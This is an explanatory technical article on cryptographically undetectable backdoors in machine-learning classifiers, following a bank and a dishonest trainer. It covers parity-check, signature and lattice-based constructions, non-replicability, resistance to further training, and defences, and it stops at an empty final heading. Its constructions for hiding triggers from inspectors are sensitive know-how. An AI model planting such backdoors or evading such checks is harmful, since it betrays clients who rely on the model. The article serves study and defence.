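# Undetectable backdoors that imitate robust classifiers, and noise as a defence against them

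## Classifiers, adversarial examples and planted backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. Researchers have built backdoors into neural networks since at least 2017, and for several years they published new ways to hide backdoors and new ways to find them in turn. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used definitions and proofs from cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even in a model that appears robust to small changes in its input. They also proposed a defence called smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input and does not depend on finding the backdoor.

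The running example is a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loan applications based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train it. Snoogle delivers a model that works well, but it has also built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval with a tiny edit to the application, for instance to the last digits of the amount. Snoogle then sells these edits on the side as a "profile-cleaning" service. Snoogle is the planter, the bank is the client, the secret that Snoogle keeps is the backdoor key, and the edit to the application is the trigger.

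The bank can check the model by running it on past applications that were held back and counting the mistakes. This measures accuracy on typical applications well, but it is a poor way to find triggered ones. If a random application had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of carrying a valid trigger, a test on a million applications would include one with probability below 10⁻²⁴, and a test on a billion with probability below 10⁻²¹. The bank cannot write triggered applications itself either, because it does not know what they look like. Or Zamir, one of the four authors, called it "inherently dangerous" to use a network exactly as an outside trainer delivered it, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022).

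### Inputs, distances and robustness

A classifier is a function h from lists of d numbers to two labels, written −1 and +1. A loan application might need a few dozen numbers, while a colour image needs three per pixel, so a picture of 400 by 400 pixels has d = 480,000. Goldwasser and colleagues define the ground truth f, the correct function, as the average label of each input. If 80% of applicants with profile x repay (+1) and 20% default (−1), then f(x) = 0.6. The planter controls h but not f.

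Two measures of the distance between x and x′ matter: the number of coordinates in which they differ, and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the inputs consist of zeros and ones, changing k coordinates gives a Euclidean distance of √k. For other inputs, the distance can be small by the first measure and large by the second, as when a single coordinate changes by a large amount.

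An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's answer becomes wrong, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of "wrong" in use. Under these, the answer on the changed input is wrong if it differs from the model's answer on the original input, from the correct label of the original input, or from the correct label of the changed input. All three agree when the model was correct on the original input and the edit is too small to change the correct answer, as in the loan case. If a larger edit raises the stated income from 20,000 to 80,000 and the decision flips, the first definition counts the result as an adversarial example even though the new decision may be right.

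A model is robust within radius r if no change of size up to r alters its answer much. For models with real-valued outputs, such as a score between −1 and +1, the Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of points. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.01, a change of length 10 to any input moves the score by at most 0.1. A classifier that outputs only −1 or +1 on continuous inputs has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it gives every input the same label, because two points on either side of its boundary can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by 2.

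### What counts as a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of training. It draws labelled data as an honest trainer would and returns a model h′ together with a key bk. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The trigger's size can be at most γ, and the equation must hold for every x in a stated set of inputs, ideally all of them. Snoogle runs Backdoor once and Activate for each paying customer. When the output is a score, Activate also takes a target, +1 or −1, and must bring the score within β of that target.

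Nothing so far concerns hiding. A model with a plain line of code that reverses the decision whenever the amount ends in 7777 would qualify. Undetectability is a separate property, and it is relative to some honest training algorithm, Train. A tester receives a model, which came either from Train or from Backdoor, and outputs 0 or 1. The tester's advantage is the gap between the probability of a 1 in the two cases. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has negligible advantage (both words have exact meanings, given below). How much the tester may see decides the strength of the claim:

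- Black-box undetectable: the tester may submit inputs and read the outputs, nothing else.
- White-box undetectable: the tester has the complete model, including all the weights.

In a weaker version, the tester learns only averages, such as the expected error. The bank with its held-out applications is in that position. In all these versions, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the tester's access, whereas much of the security literature uses them for what the attacker can see.

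To be undetectable, Backdoor must yield accurate models if Train does, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test that could otherwise tell them apart. The bank therefore gets a good loan model, but one that contains Snoogle's backdoor.

Those edits leak information, because every customer of the profile-cleaning service sees an application before and after. If the trigger is always the same edit, one such pair reveals it. One of the two main constructions in the 2022 paper has this weakness. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who both have the model, but only the first can request triggered versions of inputs, as many as it has time for. Each has to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. For every attacker of the first kind, there must be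 one of the second kind that succeeds almost as often.

The definition excludes pairs whose altered input the attacker received in answer to a request. Otherwise the attacker could take a triggered input, pick an ordinary point next to it, and present the two as a discovery. The definition is comparative because a model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find, so requiring that nobody find any would often be impossible to satisfy. If the honest algorithm is robust, though, the guarantee is in effect absolute, meaning that triggers exist for every input but nobody without the key can find a new one.

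### Efficient testers, negligible advantage and proof by reduction

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter n, which the planter can raise for more security (the inputs must be at least about n bits long). The tester may make random choices. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not, although 2⁻ⁿ stays below 1/n¹⁰ only from n = 59 onward. The definition separates them because an efficient tester with a supply of fresh models can repeat a test often enough to turn an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ into near certainty, but cannot do so with an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ. Both definitions describe growth rates, so they don't determine how many years or dollars it would take to break any particular model.

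No one can try every tester, so the proofs work by reduction. Take a planter who runs the honest training program unchanged and tampers only with its random numbers. Where the program calls for numbers from a source N, the planter supplies numbers from a source P, which carry a hidden pattern. Assume that no efficient algorithm can tell N from P. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that some efficient tester tells backdoored models from honest ones with advantage a.
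2. Take a batch of numbers of unknown origin and run the training program on them. If they came from N, the result is an honest model. If they came from P, it is a backdoored one.
3. Hand the model to the tester and repeat its answer. This procedure tells N from P with the same advantage a, and it takes only the time of one training run plus one test.
4. So a must be negligible, or the assumption about N and P was false.

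The white-box proof by Goldwasser and colleagues has this structure, and its assumption rests on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The conclusion covers even testers that nobody has invented yet, but an algorithm that solved the underlying problem would remove the guarantee.

Some undetectability results hold even when the tester has unlimited time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers. Its backdoors are of a different type: they make the model treat distant inputs as nearly identical. Honest and tampered networks have such similar distributions that no tester, however slow, gets an advantage much above √(m/n). This bound shrinks as the compression grows, but it is not negligible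 in the cryptographic sense, and the paper gives a quick test that achieves an advantage of that order. So this kind of guarantee and the kind that limits the tester's time do not imply each other.

Reductions can also work against a planter. In much of the literature the attacker only corrupts training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. A training run that installs such a rule has learned it from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. For the same reason, an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters matched both conclusions. The attacker's success and the defender's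 reconstruction rose together when the secret was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender does need examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get. The result does not cover the planter of 2022, who tampers with the random numbers or writes the mechanism into the network directly.

### Planted backdoors and natural adversarial examples

Since Activate produces adversarial examples, one might ask what a backdoor adds to a world in which ordinary networks already have plenty. Goldwasser and colleagues give four differences:

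- Even if the honest algorithm guarantees models with no adversarial examples, a planter can return a model that looks the same and yet has a misclassified neighbour next to every input.
- Anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example. A planted one takes the key.
- Proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data does not rule out a backdoor, because the planter can work through the program's random numbers.
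- Planted triggers can be much smaller, about d^ε for some small ε > 0, against about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4 that is 10 against 100.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper never analyses how well an attacker can do without the key. They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that in the lattice-based construction someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key therefore gives an attacker no special power there, although the tampering is still undetectable. The comparison of sizes is also loose. The figure √d comes from a theorem that adversarial examples must exist at about that distance when inputs are evenly spread, and the theorem doesn't rule out much closer ones in a real network.

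### The geometric limit on yes/no classifiers

The theorem is easiest to see on strings of d zeros and ones, all equally likely. Let the classifier output +1 when more than half the digits are ones. The number of ones has mean d/2 and standard deviation √d/2, which are 5,000 and 50 when d = 10,000. About 95% of strings therefore have between 4,900 and 5,100 ones, and flipping about 100 digits or fewer (1% of the total) moves them across the boundary. By an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem on how slowly a set can grow when one adds its neighbours), sets defined by a count of ones grow slowest, so no other even split keeps more strings far from the boundary.

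Diochnos and colleagues applied the same inequality to a classifier's mistakes. For any problem on such strings and any classifier with a 1% error rate, an attacker who may flip 1.17√d digits can, when d is large, push half of all strings into the region where the classifier is truly wrong. With 2.34√d flips, the attacker can do this to 99% of strings. The constants come from the bell curve. In the case least favourable to the attacker, the mistakes are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. That tail begins 2.33 standard deviations below the middle, a distance of about 1.163√d flips, so the attacker can move any string in the lower half into it with at most that many flips.

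For inputs with continuous coordinates between 0 and 1, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound in Euclidean length. Suppose that the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, and that the density of the class never exceeds U. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

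1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(This form corrects a misprint in the exponent.) For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the bound is 98.6%. The dimension does not appear in the bound, so a step of length 1 is still enough in 10,000 dimensions, where the cube's diagonal has length 100.

The guarantee from the formula above depends on the data being spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If the classes sit in small regions that are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no general method for finding it. Real images seem to meet at least the first condition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of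 Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated class volumes in three image collections at several resolutions. The volumes were so small that the formula returned a negative number and so guaranteed nothing.

Yet the attacks got easier. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to fool one standard model in 90% of cases fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 by 400. Part of that drop is due to the choice of measure. The larger pictures have 39 times as many coordinates, so the Euclidean length of the change roughly doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29. Both lengths are still tiny, and the geometric theorem cannot explain why such small changes are enough. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already concluded from measurements on data that this geometry is not the sole cause of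 the weakness. For real images, then, the limit is a reason for caution about general guarantees, and the cause of their adversarial examples remains an open question.

A client facing an unknown planter wants a general guarantee, which is not available for a classifier that must answer yes or no at every point. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two weaker alternatives. The first lets the model abstain. In the example with 10,000 digits, ten flips can reverse the majority rule on about 16% of strings. If the model outputs "don't know" whenever the count is within ten of 5,000, it refuses roughly those 16%, and no change of twenty flips or fewer can then turn a yes into a no. The second uses a real-valued output. Let the score be the number of ones minus 5,000, divided by 100 and cut off at −1 and +1. Ten flips then move the score by at most 0.1 on any string, and it still separates strings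 with many ones from strings with few. This is why the guarantee for smoothing applies to scores. If a bank approves every application scoring above zero, it is using a yes/no classifier again, and a few flips can reverse decisions near the boundary. Sending middling scores to a loan officer avoids this but takes up the officer's time.

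## Proofs against a tester who can only query the model

Suppose the bank can only send applications to Snoogle's server and read the scores, without seeing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can then give any model, however it was produced, a backdoor that no efficient test can reveal. The planter adds a check to the finished model. If an input passes the check, the model returns the answer the planter wants, and otherwise it returns its ordinary answer.

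### A backdoor made of parity checks

The simplest check needs no cryptography. The planter splits the d input coordinates into n groups of about equal size and picks "odd" or "even" at random for each group. An input passes if the number of non-negative coordinates in each group matches the planter's choice for that group. The new model h′ computes the old model h and the check in parallel, then returns h(x) if x fails and the sign of one reserved coordinate if x passes.

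An input fixed in advance passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because each group has the prescribed parity with probability 1/2 and the planter made the n choices independently. This probability comes from the planter's random choices, so it is the same for real photographs as for random strings.

The planter can make an input pass by changing at most n + 1 coordinates. The planter gives the reserved coordinate the desired sign, then flips the sign of one other coordinate in each group whose parity is wrong. For example, suppose twelve coordinates are split into three groups of four, whose parities must be odd, even and odd. An input with 3, 2 and 0 non-negative numbers in the groups fails only in the last group, so flipping one sign there is enough.

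Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2048 as a typical size. On a colour picture with d = 480,000, the trigger changes at most 2,049 coordinates, or 0.4% of them, and the chance of setting it off by accident is below 10⁻⁶¹⁶. But this trigger isn't small compared with natural adversarial examples, because the bound of Diochnos and colleagues for 99% of uniformly distributed binary strings of this length is 1,621 flips. The claim that planted triggers are much smaller than natural ones is about growth rates, and √d exceeds 2,049 only when d is above about 4.2 million.

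A tester who only submits queries has almost no chance of finding an input that passes the parity check. Any given input passes under exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible lists of "odd" and "even", so each query rules out at most one list. The probability that q queries reveal a difference between h and h′ is therefore at most q/2ⁿ. This bound needs no unproved assumption and holds however much computing time the tester has.

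The proofs assume that a tester sees only the answers to their own queries. Anyone who reads the network can find the groups and the list, and then trigger the backdoor at will. Someone with enough triggered inputs can also recover the list by elimination, because the parity conditions are linear equations in bits. Some of Snoogle's customers could therefore pool their edited applications and open a rival service.

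### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme lets a sender prove that a message came from them. It consists of three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign takes sk and a message and returns a signature. Verify takes vk, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects. Software companies sign their updates this way, so any computer can check where an update came from, but only the company can sign a new one.

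In the game that defines security, an attacker receives vk and may request signatures on as many messages of its choice as it has time for. It wins if it then outputs a message with a valid signature and did not receive that same pair in answer to a request. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with negligible probability. "Strongly" means that a new signature counts as a win even on a message the attacker has already had signed.

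Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme lets anyone check a signature but makes forging one hard. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. To sign one bit, the signer picks two random strings a₀ and a₁ and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁) as the verification key. The signature on 0 is a₀, and the signature on 1 is a₁. Anyone can apply f to the signature and compare the result with the key, but someone who has seen only a₀ would have to invert f to sign a 1. A 256-bit message needs 256 pairs, and each key can sign only one message. Later schemes removed that limit, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do.

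Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. That question was still open at the end of November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might settle it. If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist and every signature scheme is forgeable in theory, although the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that practical breaks need not follow. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for the backdoor theorem, because one-way functions need problems that are hard on typical instances, not only on the worst ones.

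Individual schemes are more likely to fail than the general assumption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that it would be "astonishing good luck" if all current cryptographic protocols survived the new AI mathematicians. The theorem would still hold if any one scheme were broken, since a planter could use another. But a model that already contained the broken scheme would become more dangerous, because anyone who could read its verification key could forge triggers.

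### The signature construction

Let the inputs be strings of d bits, and write each one as x = (w, y, s). Here s is the last n bits, where n is now the length of a signature, y is the single bit before them, and w is everything else. The backdoored model contains the verification key and works as follows:

h′(w, y, s) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), s) accepts,

h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s) otherwise.

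The backdoor key is the signing key sk. To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to 0, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature over s. The score is then exactly +1. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the new input is within a Euclidean distance of √(n + 1) of the original. For a 512-bit signature, the limits are 513 bits and a distance of about 22.6.

The input must be long enough to hold all this. A photograph has ample room, and if its coordinates are real numbers, their signs can carry the bits. A loan application with a few dozen numbers has room only in digits that nobody normally uses. Rounding every amount to whole dollars would destroy a signature stored there, because one wrong bit makes it invalid. However, the planter can add an error-correcting code so that triggers tolerate some noise.

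The construction doesn't depend on the internals of h. Snoogle runs the agreed training program honestly and adds the check afterwards, so the theorem covers every training method, including any that guarantees robust models. The construction doesn't need the training data either, so someone who handles only the finished model on its way to the client could also add the check.

The proof of black-box undetectability shows that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. Suppose an efficient tester can distinguish h′ from h with advantage a. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so with probability at least a, the tester must submit an input that contains one. A forger who has received only vk can train a model h, add the check with vk, let the tester query the result, and run Verify on each query. The first query that passes is a forgery. The forger therefore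 succeeds with probability at least a, so a must be negligible.

For black-box undetectability alone, this is no better than the parity check, which did not need the assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption and as sufficient in the black-box setting. The assumption adds protection against people who know more than a tester who can only query the model.

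### What the weights give away

The forger in that proof has every weight of both models. It could give them all to the tester and the argument would still hold, because h′ contains vk but not sk. So even someone who reads all the weights of h and h′ cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ.

In particular, the accuracies of h′ and h differ by a negligible amount. Except with negligible probability, a search for adversarial examples that starts from the weights of h′ will find only examples that h also misclassifies. If h is robust, the search fails, even though every input has a nearby input that h′ misclassifies.

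Someone who reads the weights may still see the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they make "no effort to hide the signature scheme" from such a reader. A reader who recognises it knows that the model has a backdoor but can't produce a triggered input. The bank could then cut out the check and recover h, or keep the check and use it to screen applications, since recognising a valid signature requires only vk. It could also find Snoogle's past customers by running Verify over its archive. The construction therefore fully protects the planter only against a client who has no access to the weights or doesn't look at them.

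A planter can make the signature check less conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some lattice-based schemes have a Verify algorithm that fits into four layers, so a network of depth d becomes one of depth max(d, 4). For other schemes, the signature can include a complete record of the verification, and the network checks all the steps at once. This keeps the check shallow but lengthens the signature, which enlarges the trigger. Neither version is proven to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) instead hides the check by program obfuscation.

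### Why old triggers do not yield new ones

A customer of the profile-cleaning service has an application with a signature on its contents. The customer can resubmit it, but changing even one character of the address changes w and makes the signature invalid. Someone who has bought a thousand cleaned applications can't use them to make another, for the same reason.

To prove non-replicability, one has to show that a customer who can request triggered inputs does hardly better than an outsider who has only the model. The outsider can imitate the customer's situation in full:

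1. The outsider generates a fresh pair of keys and replaces vk in a copy of h′ with the new verification key.
2. The outsider runs the customer's attack on this copy and answers every request for a triggered input with the new signing key. Nothing looks different to the customer, because the copy is exactly as likely as the original to have come from Snoogle.
3. The attack ends with two nearby inputs that the copy classifies differently. If either carried a valid signature and was not an answer to a request, it would be a forgery. Strong unforgeability matters here, because an old application with a fresh signature would also be a new input.
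4. So, except with negligible probability, neither input sets off the check. Both get the ordinary answers of h, and the pair works equally well on the original h′.

The published definition has a small gap at the third step. It bars the customer from submitting a received trigger as the second input of the pair, but not as the first. Read literally, it therefore counts a triggered application followed by its original as a discovery. Banning received triggers as either input closes the gap without changing the construction.

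In the conference version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that non-replicability, together with black-box undetectability, keeps users from reverse-engineering the backdoor, whether to exploit it or to defend against it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the non-replicability theorem and adapts the construction to image classifiers.

This kind of protection requires one-way functions. Suppose that honest training yields robust models, so that nobody without the key should be able to find an adversarial example in h′. A function maps the planter's random numbers and training data to h′. If someone could invert this function, they would obtain random numbers and data that produce h′, and rerunning Backdoor on them would give a working key. So if such a backdoor exists and the training data are easy to sample, the function must be one-way.

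### Signatures in defence of a classifier

Before digital signatures were used to plant backdoors, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) used them defensively, to build classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are too hard for an efficient attacker to find.

The construction starts from any classifier h that has a small error rate α and that an attacker can fool by flipping b bits. It then changes the task so that every input x arrives with a signature on x and the matching verification key, which is encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid and reports tampering if not.

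An efficient attacker who changes x needs a new signature and cannot forge one. Replacing the key with the attacker's own would take too many flips because of the error-correcting code. Changing only the signature leaves x and its label unchanged. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, even with a budget of flips proportional to n. An attacker with unlimited time can find a misclassified neighbour of x and then try all signatures until one is valid. This takes only b flips plus the length of a signature, which can be very short compared with n.

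The proof depends heavily on the classifier being allowed to report tampering, but some systems, such as one that reads traffic signs, must always give an answer. Garg and colleagues constructed a task for such systems, in which the correct label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Genuine inputs labelled 1 carry n copies of the signature, so an attacker who can make only limited changes to the input cannot spoil them all. Efficient attackers have a negligible chance of success, while attackers with unlimited computing power can turn every 0 into a 1, making the classifier wrong half the time. But the task is artificial, since the label only records whether the input has a valid signature.

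They also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task whose data are easy to sample, then it is possible to efficiently generate puzzles that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve except with negligible probability. Solving each basic puzzle means finding a misclassified neighbour of a random input, and combining many basic puzzles produces one that is hard enough. This kind of defence therefore also requires some assumption about hard problems. Garg and colleagues left open whether it must yield one-way functions. The argument for backdoors above goes further because the planter produces the puzzle together with its solution.

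The defence works because honest inputs carry signatures and the attacker lacks one. The backdoor reverses this arrangement, so that the holder of the key succeeds by adding a signature that honest inputs don't have. Planting the backdoor is easier because it only requires adding a check to the model, whereas the defender has to change the data, and photographs don't normally come with a signature made before an attacker could tamper with them. Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow a similar defence.

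### Further training

A client who has the weights may train the model further on its own data to try to erase a backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a tiny change in it would alter the loss (a measure of the model's errors), so it leaves a weight alone if such a change has no effect.

The signature check rejects every input that the client can produce, so it contributes nothing to the output on those inputs. If the last unit of the check is flat below its threshold, tiny changes in the check's weights don't alter this, so further training leaves the check intact while the rest of the network learns. Goldwasser and colleagues give this as the intuition for why most natural versions of the backdoor survive further training. The argument assumes that the client has no triggered inputs, so it wouldn't cover a bank that had collected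 some of Snoogle's edited applications and trained on them with correct labels.

They prove that for every network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and can't be changed by gradient descent. This holds for any loss and any number of steps. N′ is larger than N only by a constant factor, and the planter can build it in time proportional to the size of N.

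The proof places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. When the copies agree, the sum is 0 or 3, so the final unit's threshold could be anywhere between those values without changing the output. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every derivative is zero. Gradient descent updates the weights using only these derivatives, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

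The theorem applies only to units that output 0 or 1, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere even without the copies. Networks trained by gradient descent normally use units with useful derivatives. The proof also covers only losses that depend on the weights only through the network's output, which excludes the penalty for large weights that many training programs add, since that penalty has its own gradient. The majority vote also doesn't protect against methods that disturb many weights at once, such as adding random noise to all of them, because two copies may then fail together.

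A completely frozen network would also arouse suspicion, because a client who trained it on new data would see that no weight moved. Inspecting the weights would reveal three identical copies. Retraining from scratch with a program and data that the client controls removes the backdoor, but the client then has to do the work it hired Snoogle to do.

Goldwasser and colleagues left as an open problem whether the lattice-based backdoor, whose triggers all make the same edit, survives further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built and tested that backdoor but did not measure its persistence.

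## Proofs against an inspector who can read the weights

The signature check is a separate component of the network, so a client with the weights can find and remove it. To pass a full inspection, a backdoored network must have the same architecture as an honest one, and its weights must look as if honest training had produced them. This is impossible if honest training uses no random numbers, because the data then determine the model, and a client who has the data can rerun the training and compare. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore chose a training method that draws many of its weights at random and never adjusts them. Their planter follows this method on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern.

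### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method in 2007. It builds a network with one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the trainer draws a vector gᵢ of d independent standard normal numbers and a shift bᵢ between 0 and 1. The unit then computes the feature

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each feature is a wave across the space of inputs, with a random direction, wavelength and starting point. The trainer leaves the waves as they are and fits only the last layer, which has one weight wᵢ per feature. The classifier's answer is the sign of the score

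w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

The waves are useful because they encode distance. Over the random draws, the product φ(x)φ(y) averages ½ · exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), so nearby inputs have similar features and distant inputs have unrelated ones. With enough features (m has to grow slightly faster than d), the average over the actual features is close to this value. A linear rule on the features can then follow a curved boundary in the original space, so the trainer only needs a standard method for fitting linear rules. The backdoor works with any such method, including those that certify the linear rule as robust, though that certificate doesn't establish whether the honest network as a whole is robust.

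### A secret direction that reverses every feature

The planter picks a secret vector v as the backdoor key, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1/2, 7/2 or 19/2. In the directions perpendicular to v, gᵢ varies exactly as in an honest network. The shifts, the data and the training of the last layer are as agreed.

To trigger the backdoor, the planter adds v to the input. Each feature becomes

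φᵢ(x + v) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, v⟩) ≈ −φᵢ(x),

because 2π times a half-integer is an odd multiple of π, and a shift by an odd multiple of π reverses the sign of a cosine. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1, the feature is cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨g, v⟩ = 3.5, the trigger raises the sum to 3.6, and the feature becomes cos 1296°, or about −0.81.

The trigger flips the sign of every feature, so it also flips the sign of the score, whatever the weights of the last layer. Suppose three features have the values −0.9, 0.3 and −0.6, and their weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The score is −0.6, a refusal. The trigger changes it to +0.6, an approval. The key would therefore still work if Snoogle supplied only the random first layer and the bank trained the last layer on its own data.

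The inner products are not exactly half-integers, so the reversal is only approximate. If each one is within δ of a half-integer, each feature is off by at most 2πδ, and the score by at most 2πδ√m when the last layer's weight vector has length 1. The planter can make δ smaller than any chosen power of 1/d. The theorem assumes that the score of every valid input is at least some fixed power of 1/m away from zero, so a small enough δ guarantees that the label flips. An input closer to the boundary might not flip, but a tiny step already changes its label, and a standard search for adversarial examples would find such a step.

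The key can only reverse an answer, so besides turning refusals into approvals, it also turns approvals into refusals. Adding it twice restores the original answer, because twice a half-integer is a whole number, which returns every wave to its starting value. Snoogle would therefore check the model's decision first and edit only the applications the model refuses.

### Why the pattern is hard to find

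The secrecy of v rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. Fix a secret direction u of length 1 and a number γ. Each sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here e is a small normally distributed error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. In the alternative case, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of y. The problem is to tell which kind of samples one has.

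With γ = 20 and ⟨y, u⟩ = 0.73, the product is 14.6 and z is about 0.6. A solver who knew u could predict every z and solve the problem immediately. But if the solver's guess differs from u by a vector of length 0.05, the prediction for γ⟨y, u⟩ is typically off by about 1, and its fractional part is practically unrelated to z. The solver therefore gets almost no feedback for improving a guess step by step.

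We can turn such samples into first-layer weights by keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to 1/2. For these, γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer, so they have the required pattern with v = γu. If z was random, the same selection leaves ordinary normal vectors, like those an honest trainer would draw. Anyone who could tell the planter's weights from honest ones could therefore solve the original problem.

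Cryptographers call the selected vectors "Gaussian pancakes" because they lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to u. With γ = 20, the layers are 1/20 of a standard deviation apart, and about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. They are so close together that the mean and variance along u are almost exactly those of an honest draw, so spectral detection methods, which look for directions with unusual variance, find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite proofs from 2017 and 2019 that, for closely related problems, any algorithm using only estimated averages of the data needs superpolynomial effort. A tester with unlimited time could still succeed by trying all directions, because an honest network with a first layer this wide has no direction in which all the inner products land next to half-integers.

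### The reduction from lattice problems

A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The vectors (7, 3) and (9, 4), for instance, generate every point of the plane with whole-number coordinates. The shortest non-zero vector in that lattice has length 1, even though both basis vectors are more than seven times as long. Finding short vectors is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods for finding the shortest take exponential time as the dimension grows. The proof uses two approximate versions of the task, both for lattices of dimension n and an approximation factor α that is some polynomial in n:

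- GapSVP: decide whether the shortest non-zero vector is shorter than a given length l or at least αl long, given that one of the two is true.
- SIVP: find n linearly independent lattice vectors, each at most α times as long as the longest vector in the best possible set.

The hypothesis is that polynomial-time quantum algorithms cannot solve both problems. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors would yield efficient quantum algorithms for both. Goldwasser and colleagues require γ to be at least 2√d and the error e to shrink no faster than some power of 1/d. The general reduction for tampered random numbers extends the guarantee from the first-layer weights to the whole network.

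This kind of result is valuable because it links the average case to the worst case. A tester that succeeds only on weights the planter draws at random would still yield an algorithm that works on every lattice, including the hardest, so the planter doesn't have to worry that its random draws are easy instances. Bruna and colleagues' step from lattices to samples requires a quantum computer, so the hypothesis concerns quantum algorithms even if the client only has ordinary hardware.

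### How small the trigger is

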